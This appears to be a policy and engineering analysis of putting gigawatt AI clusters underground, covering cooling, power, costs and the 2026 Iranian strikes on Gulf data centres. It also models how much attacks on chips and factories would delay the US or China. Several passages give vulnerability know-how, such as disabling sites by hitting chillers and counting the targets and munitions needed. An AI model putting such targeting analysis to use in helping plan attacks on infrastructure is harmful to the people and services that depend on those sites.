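Removing one gigawatt of heat with water that warms by 10 degrees Celsius takes about 24 tonnes of water a second, enough to fill an Olympic swimming pool in under two minutes. A gigawatt is a billion joules a second, and each kilogram of water absorbs about 4,190 joules per degree, or 41,900 joules over 10 degrees. At three metres per second, the flow needs four pipes 1.6 metres across going in and four more coming out. Letting the water warm by 20 degrees would halve the flow.

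Air could not do the same job, because removing a gigawatt of heat by warming air 10 degrees would take about 83,000 cubic metres of air a second. Even if the air moved at 10 metres per second, the shafts would need a combined opening of 8,300 square metres, larger than a football pitch. The enrichment hall in the table would need only about 12 square metres.

The surrounding rock would not help much with cooling either, because granite conducts heat slowly. If the walls stayed 20 degrees warmer than the rock behind them, each square metre would be losing only about 5 watts after a year. A cavern with 200,000 square metres of walls, floor and roof would lose about a megawatt that way, a thousandth of the cluster's heat. Semafor reports that lower temperatures underground reduce the equipment and energy needed for cooling, which can be true of a small server room because it produces far less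 heat.

Pumping the cooling water would take just a few megawatts for a site one kilometre from its coolers. In a closed loop, the weight of the water going down balances the weight of the water coming up, so the pumps only have to overcome friction.

The difficulty is at the surface, where the water has to release its heat. Cooling towers that relied entirely on evaporation would lose about 36,000 tonnes of water a day. Dry coolers, which work like a car radiator, lose no water but have to move tens of thousands of cubic metres of air a second, so they need a large open area. Beside a fjord or a deep lake, it would be better to draw in cold water through one tunnel and return it through another, so that the only openings were under water.

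### Digging the halls

At about 130 kilowatts a rack, a one-gigawatt cluster needs some 7,700 racks. Each takes up about three square metres including its share of the aisles, which gives the 23,000 square metres in the table. Transformers, pumps, heat exchangers and workshops need several times that area. A reasonable estimate for the total is 100,000 square metres, which with 10-metre ceilings means removing a million cubic metres of rock.

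Denser racks would shrink the halls. Nvidia announced a 600-kilowatt rack design in 2025. A gigawatt cluster would need fewer than 1,700 of these racks, which would need about 5,000 square metres. But the cluster would still draw the same power and release the same heat, so it would need the same power lines, pipes and coolers.

Builders would dig rows of halls with thick pillars of rock between them, because the roof of one enormous room would fall in. If each hall were 20 metres wide and 200 metres long, the site would need 25 of them, spread over an area roughly half a kilometre on each side. The mountain would have to provide enough cover across that whole area, not just under its summit. A few tens of metres of sound rock would protect the halls from the MOP.

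Removing a million cubic metres of rock would cost $170 million to $1.3 billion at the civilian tunnelling rates in the previous section. That is a small part of the price of a cluster.

Engineers have already put machines, high-voltage cables and pipes on this scale inside a mountain. The Dinorwig hydroelectric station in Wales, which opened in 1984, has about 1.7 gigawatts of turbines in caverns inside a slate mountain. Water can flow through it at nearly 400 tonnes a second, 16 times the flow that the cluster's cooling loop would need. But Dinorwig sends most of the water's energy out of the mountain as electricity, whereas a cluster would turn its electricity supply into heat inside the mountain.

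### Power, fibre and new chips

A few sets of cables can carry a gigawatt through a tunnel at 400,000 volts, where the current is about 1,400 amps. The operator would have to put large transformers underground, because lowering the voltage to 33,000 volts at the surface would make the current 12 times higher, and the tunnel would need dozens of cables. The cables still have to connect to the grid, usually at an open-air substation.

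Generating the power inside the mountain is hardly practical at this size. Diesel generators would burn about six million litres of fuel a day, and they would need air, an exhaust and more cooling. An operator would more likely protect only enough backup power to run the pumps, controls and storage, and accept that training stops when the grid connection fails.

Fibre-optic cable is the easiest connection to protect because it is thin and cheap, and can follow several routes. A training site may barely need it, because an operator who isolates the network, as described earlier, brings in data on drives and sends out very little. A site that runs AI services for the public needs fibre all the time.

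Workers have to move chips in and out throughout the site's life. A one-gigawatt cluster with 72 chips in each rack has over half a million chips. If they last five years, workers have to replace about four racks a day, each weighing well over a tonne. Some chips fail sooner. Meta reported that during 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the work 220 times. That is about 9 per cent a year, close to the failure rate of Iran's early centrifuges. At the same rate, the one-gigawatt cluster would have nearly 140 such faults a day. Staff can fix some of these without a new chip, and a cluster can keep running with some chips missing, but it would gradually lose computing power if its entrances were blocked.

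| Part of the cluster | What can go underground | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data storage | All of it | Deliveries through the entrances |
| Cooling | Pumps, heat exchangers and most pipes | Towers or dry coolers, or underwater openings |
| Power | Cables, transformers and batteries | Power station, transmission lines and substation |
| Fibre | Cables near the site | Long-distance routes |

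The exposed equipment makes the site vulnerable to functional defeat. Zabelin (2026) points out in *Iran War Raises New Risks for AI Datacenters* that damage to power, cooling or fibre can disable a data centre even if its servers survive, and that many of these systems lie outside the guarded area. If the coolers stopped while the pumps kept running, the water in a loop one kilometre long in each direction would warm by another 10 degrees in about 11 minutes, so the operator would have to shut down almost at once. An underground reservoir could extend that time, but it would need 86,000 cubic metres of water for each extra hour.

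A strike on a surface cluster could destroy chips worth tens of billions of dollars, which a country under attack might not be able to replace. Chips inside a mountain would probably survive, and the operator could restart them after repairing the coolers or the substation. Zabelin says that replacing large transformers and specialised cooling equipment can take months. An operator with spares could restart sooner, unless the attacker struck again.

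A site of this size could not be kept secret. Broken rock takes up about 50% more space than solid rock, so the builders would have to dispose of 1.5 million cubic metres, enough to cover 15 hectares to a depth of 10 metres. Once the cluster was running, its coolers would show up in infrared satellite images. A rival could also study the layout while the site was being dug, as American planners did at Fordow.

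### Testing the estimates in "Superintelligence Strategy"

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang accept that a government might try to bury its data centres, but call the costs and timelines "daunting". They write that construction could take three to five times as long as a standard data centre and total spending would reach "the several hundreds of billions". They give no calculation or source for either figure. Their argument for MAIM also depends on clusters remaining vulnerable, and they want governments to agree not to fortify them.

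The time estimate is possible but looks high. According to Zabelin, builders typically put up the shell of a very large data centre in 18 to 24 months, so three to five times as long would be four and a half to ten years. A crew digging a tunnel with a 60-square-metre cross-section at three metres a day removes 180 cubic metres a day. At that rate, ten crews would need about a year and a half to remove a million cubic metres, and 20 crews would need about nine months. Adding a year for the access tunnels and 18 to 24 months to install the equipment gives three to five years, or roughly two to three times as long as on the surface.

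Construction times for real projects vary widely. Dinorwig took about ten years, and Iran has spent six on Pickaxe Mountain. The security consultant Alexey Lukatsky says underground data centres usually take at least 9 to 12 months, according to Попов (2026), in *Эксперт оценил сроки запуска подземных центров обработки данных в РФ*. He was discussing disused mines, where most of the digging is already done, and was not describing anything close to a gigawatt.

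The delay also depends on what else holds up the project. Zabelin reports that waiting for a grid connection can stretch the whole development to four to six years in major markets. Crews could dig during that wait, so burial might add little time. It would add much more for a developer that already has power and wants to build quickly. In 2024, Elon Musk's xAI set up its first large cluster in 122 days by using an existing factory.

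The cost estimate is easier to test. Zabelin cites an average construction cost of $10.7 million per megawatt in 2025, or $10.7 billion for a gigawatt, excluding chips, servers, networking and the supporting power infrastructure. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that the first phase of the UAE campus, a one-gigawatt cluster, is priced at $30 billion. In August 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors that a gigawatt costs $50 billion to $60 billion in all, including about $35 billion for Nvidia's products.

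Estimates of the extra cost of burial come mainly from Russia, where drone attacks have made the subject urgent. Denis Patrikeyev of the consultancy iKS-Consulting expects a buried data centre to cost 30 to 40 per cent more than a comparable one on the surface because of mining work, waterproofing and ventilation, according to ServerNews' *«Ростелеком» намерен строить дата-центры под землёй для защиты от БПЛА* (2026). The analyst Eldar Murtazin thinks data centres in unusual places such as caves would cost several times as much as ordinary ones, according to Lenta.ru's *Строительство дата-центров в отработанных угольных карьерах назвали слишком дорогим* (2026). Neither estimate has a published breakdown, and both concern much smaller sites than a frontier AI cluster.

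The table applies the two Russian estimates to the building alone, because a chip costs the same wherever it is installed. The low case adds 30 per cent to the building's cost, and the high case multiplies it by five.

| Cost of one gigawatt | On the surface | Underground, low | Underground, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | $11 billion | $14 billion | $54 billion |
| Chips, servers, networking and power supply | $19–49 billion | $19 billion | $49 billion |
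| Total | $30–60 billion | $33 billion | $103 billion |

The high case is hard to justify. Even at the Swiss tunnelling rate, excavation would add only about 12 per cent to the cost of the building. The cooling system would account for more. In Агентство «Москва»'s *Подземные ЦОД могут оказаться экономически нецелесообразными*, Maksim Lagutin of the consultancy B-152 named heat removal and ventilation as reasons for the extra cost. But a surface cluster needs most of the same pumps and coolers. If burial at most doubled the cost of the building, the total would be between $33 billion and $71 billion.

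A single buried gigawatt would therefore cost less than several hundred billion dollars. The building would have to cost 14 times as much as on the surface for the total to reach even $200 billion. Several hundred billion dollars does fit a five-gigawatt site, which would cost $165 billion to $515 billion underground by the same method. But that site would cost $150 billion to $300 billion on the surface, so most of the money would pay for the cluster itself rather than for burying it.

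Hendrycks and colleagues make a stronger argument about expansion. They argue that if a project needed ten times as many chips, its owner would find it prohibitively difficult to refit an underground site. Denser racks might fit into the existing halls, but going from one gigawatt to ten would require ten times the cooling water and power supply. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the power needed for the largest training runs was more than doubling every year. If that continued through four years of construction, an underground site designed to match the largest cluster would open with less than a sixteenth of the power of the largest cluster at that time. A surface site designed at the same time would also fall behind, but its owner could open it sooner and extend it more easily.

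They also warn that a rival could sabotage the project during construction or threaten something other than the data centre. Surface sites face both dangers too, though an underground site's longer construction period gives saboteurs more time. In a later essay, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue more cautiously that data centres are so large and give off so much heat that they "cannot easily be placed underground", and the engineering supports this version of the argument.

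### Existing sites and new plans

Most underground data centres occupy old mines, caves or military shelters, so their owners did not have to pay for the main excavation. *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers* (Miller, 2026) describes Pionen, a 1943 civil defence shelter about 30 metres below Stockholm that the Swedish internet company Bahnhof turned into a data centre. It was built with about 1.5 megawatts of cooling, enough for about 11 modern AI racks. Iron Mountain rents out 330,000 square feet (31,000 square metres) of data centre space in a former limestone mine in Pennsylvania. That is more than enough floor space for 7,700 racks, but the mine was not equipped with anywhere near the roughly one gigawatt of power and cooling they would need.

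Norway has larger sites because it has both mountains and cold seawater. Green Mountain runs a data center with a capacity of about 25 megawatts in a former NATO ammunition store near Stavanger. The Lefdal Mine Datacenter, in an old olivine mine beside a fjord, has room for more than 200 megawatts, according to its owners, but has been using much less. Even at full capacity, it could supply only about a fifth of the power the one-gigawatt cluster needs.

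China's best-known example is a Tencent site in Guizhou province, which has more than 30,000 square metres of floor space in hillside tunnels. Tencent planned the site for about 300,000 servers. If each used 400 watts, the site would need about 120 megawatts, although some servers may be in buildings outside the tunnels. Tencent built it mainly for cloud services and backup, before there was demand for huge training clusters. No Chinese plan for an underground cluster of a gigawatt or more is publicly known.

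The largest project that may include burial is in the UAE. After Iran attacked data centres in the Gulf in 2026, Emirati officials began revising plans for a five-gigawatt campus. In September, The Straits Times carried a Reuters report, based on six unnamed sources, that the later phases would probably be spread across the country, with some facilities underground. Officials were also considering putting the facilities with the most sensitive data, such as military data, inside mountains. The first gigawatt would continue near Abu Dhabi with some added protection.

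Reuters could not establish what the changes would cost or how long they would take. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned. Most of the UAE is flat desert, and its mountains are in the north and northeast, so a site buried in them would need new power lines. The nearby sea could absorb the heat, but its warm water would cool the chips less well than water from a Norwegian fjord.

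Russia's plans are more definite but apparently much smaller. In October 2026 its digital ministry recommended that strategic data centres still under construction go underground or into bunkers. A data centre counts as strategic if damage to it would disrupt government for at least an hour. The Insider's *Russian government urges strategic data centers to move underground* (2026) adds that the protective structures should keep cooling and power running.

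Rostelecom, Russia's largest internet provider, is discussing an underground site with the mining company Nornickel, according to Meduza's *Russian telecom giant Rostelecom to build underground data centers* (2026). The reports do not give the site's capacity. A regional governor has also proposed building data centres in open-pit coal mines, with parks above them as camouflage.

Russia has little AI compute to bury. Slashdot's *Ukraine's Drone Strikes Spur Hasty Russian Plans For Underground Data Centers* (2026) quotes an Ars Technica report that the technology company Yandex moved all three of its main supercomputers after drone strikes. Together they had fewer than 4,000 AI chips when Yandex unveiled them in 2021. A one-gigawatt cluster has more than 10,000 tonnes of racks, and moving it would require finding another gigawatt of power at the new site.

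### Burying only part of a cluster

A developer can protect a model's weights cheaply. The weights may take up about a terabyte, and Semafor notes that a server the size of two pizza boxes can store dozens of terabytes. The cheapest purpose-built bunker that Survival Condo, a Kansas builder, had priced was $45 million, most of it for 11 floors of living quarters. Renting a locked room in an existing bunker would cost far less. Keeping copies in several ordinary buildings would also protect the weights against the loss of one site, but every extra copy gives thieves another target.

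Rostelecom's deputy chairman called for a "doomsday" site to hold backups, according to Meduza's *Russian telecom operator Rostelecom proposes 'doomsday' backup data center to restore services* (2026). Meduza also reports that a company source told the Russian newspaper Vedomosti that burial would be only the last of three levels of protection, after backup copies and dispersed sites. Backups preserve a developer's trained models, but the developer still needs chips to run them or train new ones.

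Spare equipment is another good candidate for burial. A few large transformers, pumps and cooling units stored in a tunnel would need no power, and could shorten the months of repairs after an attack. Chips are less suitable as spares because they are expensive and quickly become outdated.

Thick roofs are another compromise. A one-metre concrete slab over 100,000 square metres would take about $30 million of concrete at $300 per cubic metre. The walls and columns to support its 240,000 tonnes would cost more, but the total would still be small beside $30 billion. Such a roof could stop many small drones, but a MOP would go through it. Russian operators have started with anti-drone netting, which is even cheaper. The Insider reports that all the ministry's recommended measures could raise the price of data centre services by up to 10 per cent.

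A government could also bury a small cluster to run trained models for its most important users. A ten-megawatt cluster would hold about 77 racks with some 5,500 chips, and would cost between $330 million and $1 billion if costs fell in proportion to size. The cooling loop would need one pipe about 32 centimetres across in each direction. If the coolers were destroyed, a reservoir of 21,000 cubic metres could absorb a day's heat, and 1.8 million litres of diesel would run the racks for a month. Green Mountain's halls near Stavanger already have enough capacity for such a cluster.

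## What attacks on AI compute have done and could do

In March 2026 Iran carried out what were probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centres in any war. On 1 March, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, its drones hit two sites in the UAE belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division. Within a day, another drone landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. Iran's Fars news agency said the Bahrain attack was meant to identify how such centres supported the enemy's military and intelligence work (Kahn, 2026, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). The American military runs some of its work on AWS, but AWS would not comment on the claim, and nobody has shown that the strikes disrupted any military computing.

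### What failed, and for how long

At the first UAE site, objects struck the building and started a fire. The fire brigade then shut off both the power supply and the backup generators while it worked, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. Generators can keep a data centre running when the grid fails, but not when firefighters need the whole building without power. AWS also reported structural damage, and water damage from putting out fires, in status messages copied in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026).

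AWS divides each of its regions into at least three zones, which are separate groups of data centres within 100 kilometres of each other. If one zone fails, the others are supposed to take over its work. The strikes disabled two of the UAE's three zones at once, and banking, payment and delivery services in the Gulf went down. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) notes that the disruption stayed local, unlike the worldwide outages that AWS software faults have caused.

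AWS at first expected a quick repair, but its estimates kept getting longer.

| Date (2026) | Sites | What AWS told customers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | First UAE zone hit | Several hours to reconnect, once it had permission to restore power |
| 2 March | Bahrain | At least a day |
| 3 March | UAE and Bahrain | A "prolonged" recovery |
| 30 April | UAE | Several months |
| 15 September | All of Bahrain and one UAE zone | Data and equipment beyond recovery |

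*Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reported the April estimate and counted 37 disrupted services in the UAE that week. In September AWS was still working on the other two UAE zones, including one that had been running normally in early March. It promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026).

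Bahrain suffered further losses after March. A second zone failed in April, which took the whole region offline. The conflict monitor ACLED recorded three more Iranian strikes on two Bahraini data centres between 18 and 24 July, according to ICTbusiness. Iran said it had used cruise missiles, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles*, and independent satellite images showed damage at both sites. The UAE is a better guide to what a few drones can do, because the known later strikes on AWS were in Bahrain. One UAE zone was beyond recovery, and the other two were still not back in full service after more than six months.

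### The response in the Gulf

AWS told its customers to move their work to the United States, Europe or Asia, and most did. Customers with backups elsewhere could restart from them. For data that existed only in Bahrain, AWS said it had "exhausted every option", according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026).

Iran widened its threats, naming 18 large technology companies as military targets, and about a month after the first strikes an attack damaged an Oracle data centre in Dubai, according to the Modern War Institute at West Point. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, the one-gigawatt cluster under construction near Abu Dhabi. The United States also attacked a data centre in Iran.

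The UAE's plan to spread out its AI campus and bury part of it was one result. The Straits Times reports that officials are also including drone and missile interceptors and electronic jammers in the design, and will probably add blast-resistant concrete and more backup power and cooling. The backup equipment may be the most useful, since a site that loses some of its coolers can keep running on spares.

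Investors have become more cautious but have not left. Combs (2026) reported in *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region* that speakers at an industry forum in June said major companies "aren't going to walk away" from the Gulf. But people who sell projects at a forum have reason to sound confident. In August an insurance broker said that some clients were reconsidering their plans and some insurers would not cover certain risks (Egypt Independent, *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war*, 2026).

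### What the strikes show about frontier clusters

The damaged sites were commercial buildings with fences, guards and cameras, within easy range of a country at war. The attacks show that a few cheap weapons can put a data centre out of use for months, and that repairs are slow when more attacks may follow. They provide little evidence about whether an attacker could reach a defended cluster in Texas or Inner Mongolia.

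The sites also did different work from a frontier cluster. AWS's worst losses were customers' data, whereas a developer training a model regularly saves copies of it. If one copy is stored elsewhere, the developer loses only the work since the last save when training suddenly stops. However, AWS's customers could move to data centres in Europe, while a developer that loses a gigawatt of chips is unlikely to find another gigawatt available.

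AWS has not said publicly how many servers it lost or whether any held AI chips, so the case cannot be used to estimate how much AI compute a given number of drones would destroy.

### Why exposed sites need no MOP

The MOP was built to get through rock and thick concrete, which ordinary data centres don't have. An insurer quoted by Egypt Independent describes them as, in effect, giant warehouses with very expensive equipment inside. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by Kahn, said knocking out "some of the chillers", the outdoor machines that cool a site's water, can take the site fully offline.

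Iran's long-range drones cost roughly $20,000 to $50,000 each, by commonly quoted estimates. One MOP, at $3.5 million to $8.8 million, costs as much as 70 to 440 of them. Shooting down a drone with a Patriot interceptor also costs far more than the drone, at about $4 million per interceptor. Guns, jammers and small interceptor drones are cheaper, but Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) casts doubt on whether any hardening or air defence would be reliable against sustained swarms of cheap drones.

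Damaging the coolers stops a cluster but leaves its chips intact. To destroy the chips, an attacker has to hit the server halls. That takes more weapons, but they don't need to be bunker busters, because an ordinary hall has only a light roof.

### A model of strikes on American and Chinese compute

A model published in 2026 estimates how long attacks on compute would delay the United States or China on the way to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It measures progress by effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a new training method halves the calculation needed for an equally good AI model, each chip provides twice as much effective compute.

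The model combines a forecast of worldwide chip growth with data from Epoch AI on where the largest clusters are. It starts from an estimate that China has about 14 per cent of the world's AI compute, and lowers that to 9 per cent by the date of the attack, on the assumption that the United States will have cut off some of China's imports, smuggling and remote access. It uses a second forecast, from the AI Futures Project, to convert compute into algorithmic progress. The model then removes some of the compute and calculates how much later each country reaches a given level.

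It considers attacks of three sizes:

- A minimal attack hits either the largest data centres, destroying 50 to 90 per cent of a country's compute, or the factories that make and package advanced chips.
- A medium attack hits both the data centres and the factories.
- A maximal attack also destroys 90 per cent of new compute, month after month, as it comes into service.

Striking data centres alone causes little delay, while striking only the chip factories, if it happens early enough, causes a delay almost ten times as long. A medium attack does not raise the longest possible delay much, but it stays effective later in the race. In a maximal attack, about a tenth of the planned chips get made and about a tenth of those survive, so the defender receives roughly 1 per cent of the chips it expected. Even a maximal attack causes a delay of no more than three years if it comes in the last year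 before superintelligence. Across all the cases, the delay ranges from about one to five years.

The attacks would be large, with several dozen targets by one estimate, counting both clusters and factories. A single site can contain several buildings that the attacker would have to destroy separately.

### Why early losses of chip production matter more

A much simpler calculation gives the same pattern. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the world's AI compute was growing about 3.3-fold a year. Suppose one country's compute grows at that rate, its algorithms stay the same, and a developer there needs a certain amount of compute in total to reach its goal.

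If compute grows 3.3-fold a year and the developer's goal is a year away, the developer needs 3.3 times today's compute. If an attack destroyed 90 per cent of today's compute but left the factories alone, the developer would reach its goal only when its total without the attack would have been 4.2 times today's (3.3 + 0.9). That takes 1.20 years, so the attack would delay the goal by about 2.4 months. The delay is short because today's chips are only about 30 per cent of what the developer would otherwise have in a year.

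The table compares that with an attack that cuts chip deliveries to a tenth of the planned level for as long as the developer needs, and with one that does both.

| Time left before the goal | 90% of existing compute destroyed | Deliveries cut by 90% | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | Under 1 month | 22 months | 23 months |
| One year | 2 months | 20 months | 23 months |
| Six months | 4 months | 16 months | 23 months |
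| One month | 6 months | 6 months | 23 months |

*Delay to the goal, if algorithms do not improve.*

Two years before the goal, 91 per cent of the chips the developer needs do not yet exist, so the factories are the better target. One month before, about 90 per cent are already installed, and stopping production achieves much less. Destroying the installed chips as well makes the developer depend on the factories again, so the combined attack stays effective to the end.

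Attacking the factories is most worthwhile when superintelligence is still years away, but that is also when a government would have the least evidence that the danger justified a war.

### Pooled chips and better algorithms

A country under attack could also move surviving chips from other users to its leading AI developer. Under the model's assumptions, the government gives that developer 90 per cent of the surviving chips and of all later deliveries, and the developer stops serving customers and uses all its chips for research.

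The leading developer can gain more from pooling than it loses in the attack. Suppose it had a quarter of the country's compute beforehand. In the model, 37 per cent of the leader's compute is assumed to have gone to customers, leaving about 16 per cent of the national total for research. If an attack destroyed half of the country's compute, pooling would give the leader 45 per cent of the original total, nearly three times what it previously had for research. On these numbers, the attacker would have to destroy more than about 82 per cent of the country's compute to leave the leader worse off. If the attack hit only factories, pooling would at first give the leader nearly six times its previous research compute. A Chinese blockade of Taiwan could therefore speed up the leading American developer for a while, if it frightened the government into pooling.

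Pooling would work less smoothly than this. Chips of different types, scattered over dozens of sites, cannot easily train one model together, and an isolated site would be even harder to include. Banks, hospitals and the armed forces would lose AI services they relied on. A country may also have pooled its compute already. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* predicts that China will concentrate chips in clusters of 100,000 or more so at least one of its developers can keep up with American ones. That would leave fewer spare chips to pool after an attack and make the clusters better targets.

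Better algorithms can also offset lost compute, since bombs do not destroy what researchers have already discovered. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models was halving about every eight months. At that pace, algorithms alone would make up for the loss of 90 per cent of a country's compute in about 27 months. But researchers test new algorithms on the same chips, so an attack would slow this progress.

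### The figures for late 2026

Epoch AI estimated that the world had more than 15 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, measured against an Nvidia chip from 2022. If that grew 3.3-fold, it would reach about 50 million by the end of 2026. The model bases its chip growth on work by the researcher Romeo Dean, whose 2025 forecast implies a little over 40 million. The two figures are close enough that the model's baseline does not look out of date.

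"Several dozen" is also a reasonable rough count of the targets for now. Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 would draw over 10 gigawatts. If that doubled in 2026, and three-quarters of the chips were in the United States, American AI compute would now draw about 15 gigawatts. Ninety per cent of that is 13.5 gigawatts, so an attacker would need to destroy 14 sites of one gigawatt each. Most sites are smaller. OpenAI and Oracle's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, draws about 295 megawatts, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*, and an attacker would need to destroy 46 sites of that size.

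It may not stay reasonable. The Modern War Institute lists plans for campuses of 11 gigawatts in Texas and 7.2 gigawatts in Montana, and a 9-gigawatt power station for a campus in Utah. If developers finished all three, the sites together could draw more power than the estimate above gives for all the world's AI chips in 2026. An attacker would then have fewer sites to reach, but each would be far larger and probably better defended.

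### Would the defender keep building?

The model's result depends heavily on the assumption that the defender keeps to its construction schedule despite the attack. In the simple calculation, with the goal a year away and 90 per cent of the compute destroyed, halving construction raises the delay from about two months to eight.

The model's author accepts that an attack would probably frighten off private investors and insurers, and that the government might have to pay instead. Brookings cites forecasts that the largest cloud companies alone will spend over $1 trillion a year on construction and equipment by 2027. At $50 billion to $60 billion a gigawatt, replacing 13.5 gigawatts would cost $675 billion to $810 billion, or eight to ten months of that spending. The companies could replace the lost chips only as fast as factories could make new ones.

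Evidence from the Gulf on whether builders continue after attacks is mixed. Work on the first phase of the UAE campus continued, but officials moved to scatter the rest, and AWS had given no date for restoring Bahrain six months after the first strike. But AWS could send customers abroad, and a government that believed it was racing for superintelligence would have stronger reasons to rebuild. An attack on its own territory might also remove some of the obstacles that developers now face, such as the slow grid connections, local opposition and temporary county bans on new data centres that Brookings mentions. Continued construction is plausible after a single attack but much less so if the attacker keeps returning, since few companies would install $35 billion of chips in a building they expected to lose.

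### Does AI speed up AI research?

The three-year limit also depends on AI doing more of the research that improves AI. If it does, algorithms improve faster, and the number of chips the defender needs falls faster too. In the example above, AI that tripled the pace of algorithmic progress would cut the time needed to offset a 90 per cent loss from 27 months to nine.

Developers already use AI for a growing share of this work, so the basic assumption is sound. How well it would hold after an attack is harder to judge, because automated researchers need chips too. A developer that lost 90 per cent of its compute could run fewer of them and test fewer of their ideas. Pooling compute would help, but the model may still understate the delay if experiments are the main bottleneck. It may overstate the delay if a small surviving cluster, running already very capable AI, could find large improvements.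 The result is best read as a delay of years, rather than months or decades, for a defender determined to continue.

The model also covers only compute. It leaves out attacks on power stations and the deaths of researchers, either of which could lengthen the delay.

### What the attacker would pay

Munitions are the cheapest part of an attack. CSIS puts the price of one type of cruise missile at $2.6 million, so firing 20 at each of 50 sites would cost $2.6 billion. Replacing the 13.5 gigawatts of compute would cost the defender at least $675 billion. Even if the attacker needed ten times as many missiles, they would cost less than 4% of that.

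Reaching the targets is much harder. Iran's drones only had to cross the Persian Gulf. A Tomahawk cruise missile flies about 1,600 kilometres, so the attacker has to bring ships, submarines or aircraft fairly close, and many clusters are far inland. China has few conventional weapons that can reach the middle of the United States from its own territory. If it fired intercontinental missiles with conventional warheads, American officers would have minutes to decide whether the attack was nuclear. American bombers could reach Chinese clusters, but they would have to get past air defences far stronger than Iran's.

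Smuggled drones avoid some of these problems. In June 2025 Ukraine hid more than a hundred small drones in lorries, drove them deep into Russia and used them to attack bomber bases. Drones of that size could damage exposed cooling equipment, but destroying dozens of clusters at once would require many teams working secretly in a hostile country. If the defender discovered one team, it would be alerted to the rest.

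The greatest danger to the attacker is retaliation. Any attack on this scale would be an act of war against a nuclear-armed state. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review said that the country might consider using nuclear weapons in response to a major non-nuclear attack on its infrastructure. The defender could also attack the other side's compute in return, which would set China back more than the United States in any AI race. If the United States has three-quarters of the world's AI compute and China has 14 per cent, the United States could lose four-fifths of its compute and still have about as much as China had before any retaliation.

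The United States and China both rely on the Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so either country would damage its own supply by attacking TSMC's factories. The United States would lose its main supplier. China would lose the foreign chips that it buys legally or smuggles in, and its domestic maker, SMIC, could not replace them quickly. The United States could attack SMIC alone with less harm to itself, but China would keep whatever foreign chips it could still get.

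Iran faced few of these drawbacks in March. American and Israeli aircraft were already bombing it, the targets were close, and it had almost no AI industry to lose.

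## Would rivals enter the same cycle over AI compute?

AI compute would follow the pattern of bombs and tunnels only if four things happened in order. A government would have to believe that a rival might attack its clusters, and then protect them. The rival would then have to develop a weapon or tactic to defeat that protection, and the government would have to respond with more. By December 2026, wars in the Gulf and Ukraine had produced the threat and some protection, but nobody had publicly developed a weapon to overcome it.

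### What has happened so far

After Iran attacked data centres in March 2026, the UAE responded with a plan to disperse its AI campus, bury parts of it and defend it against drones. The plan has no other obvious explanation. Iran used drones in March and hit Bahraini data centres with cruise missiles in July, but it had owned such missiles for years, so the July strike was probably a heavier attack rather than a reply to new defences. Russia's plans for underground data centres also followed attacks, and Ukraine has no known weapon designed to reach them.

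Neither the United States nor China is publicly known to have threatened the other's AI clusters. Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither side seems to be thinking in those terms. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, while most reports describe Chinese experts as seeing a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington research institute CNAS, adds that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level AI) is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide Chinese developers as it does those in Silicon Valley.

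A government could still come to believe in the threat by accident. A CNAS report recommends that Washington rehearse how it could prevent China from reaching AGI, and at what point it would act. The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, apparently describes the same report as suggesting attacks on Chinese data centres, but the recommendations listed in CNAS's summary include no such proposal. A Chinese official who saw only the database entry would have an understandable but mistaken reason to worry.

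Much of the protection under way in the United States has other causes. OpenAI, for instance, isolated its frontier training to contain its own models. *Hardened compute* (Miller, 2026) reports that governments and companies are investing in fortified data centres, but cites cooling efficiency as well as security. Other measures are only proposals, such as the American Security Project's call in *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) for Washington to classify AI data centres as critical infrastructure and set minimum standards for their physical security.

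### Why a cycle might begin

Some critics of MAIM think that any government determined to build superintelligence first would put its cluster deep underground and disconnect it from outside networks. Conventional bombs could not reach it there, and rivals could not hack into it from abroad. They would also struggle to tell whether the cluster was still catching up with older models or already making discoveries in AI research, so they would not know when to attack.

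In McNamara's account, that kind of uncertainty drove the arms race. A government that cannot see inside a mountain may prepare for the worst plausible case, even if the compute cluster there is ordinary.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy also doubt that clusters would stay exposed. They compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence. Nuclear retaliation is very likely to get through, they write, but an attack on an AI project might fail because the developer could rebuild, move training elsewhere, spread it over several sites or use hardened underground data centres. An attacker that doubts it would succeed cannot make a convincing threat.

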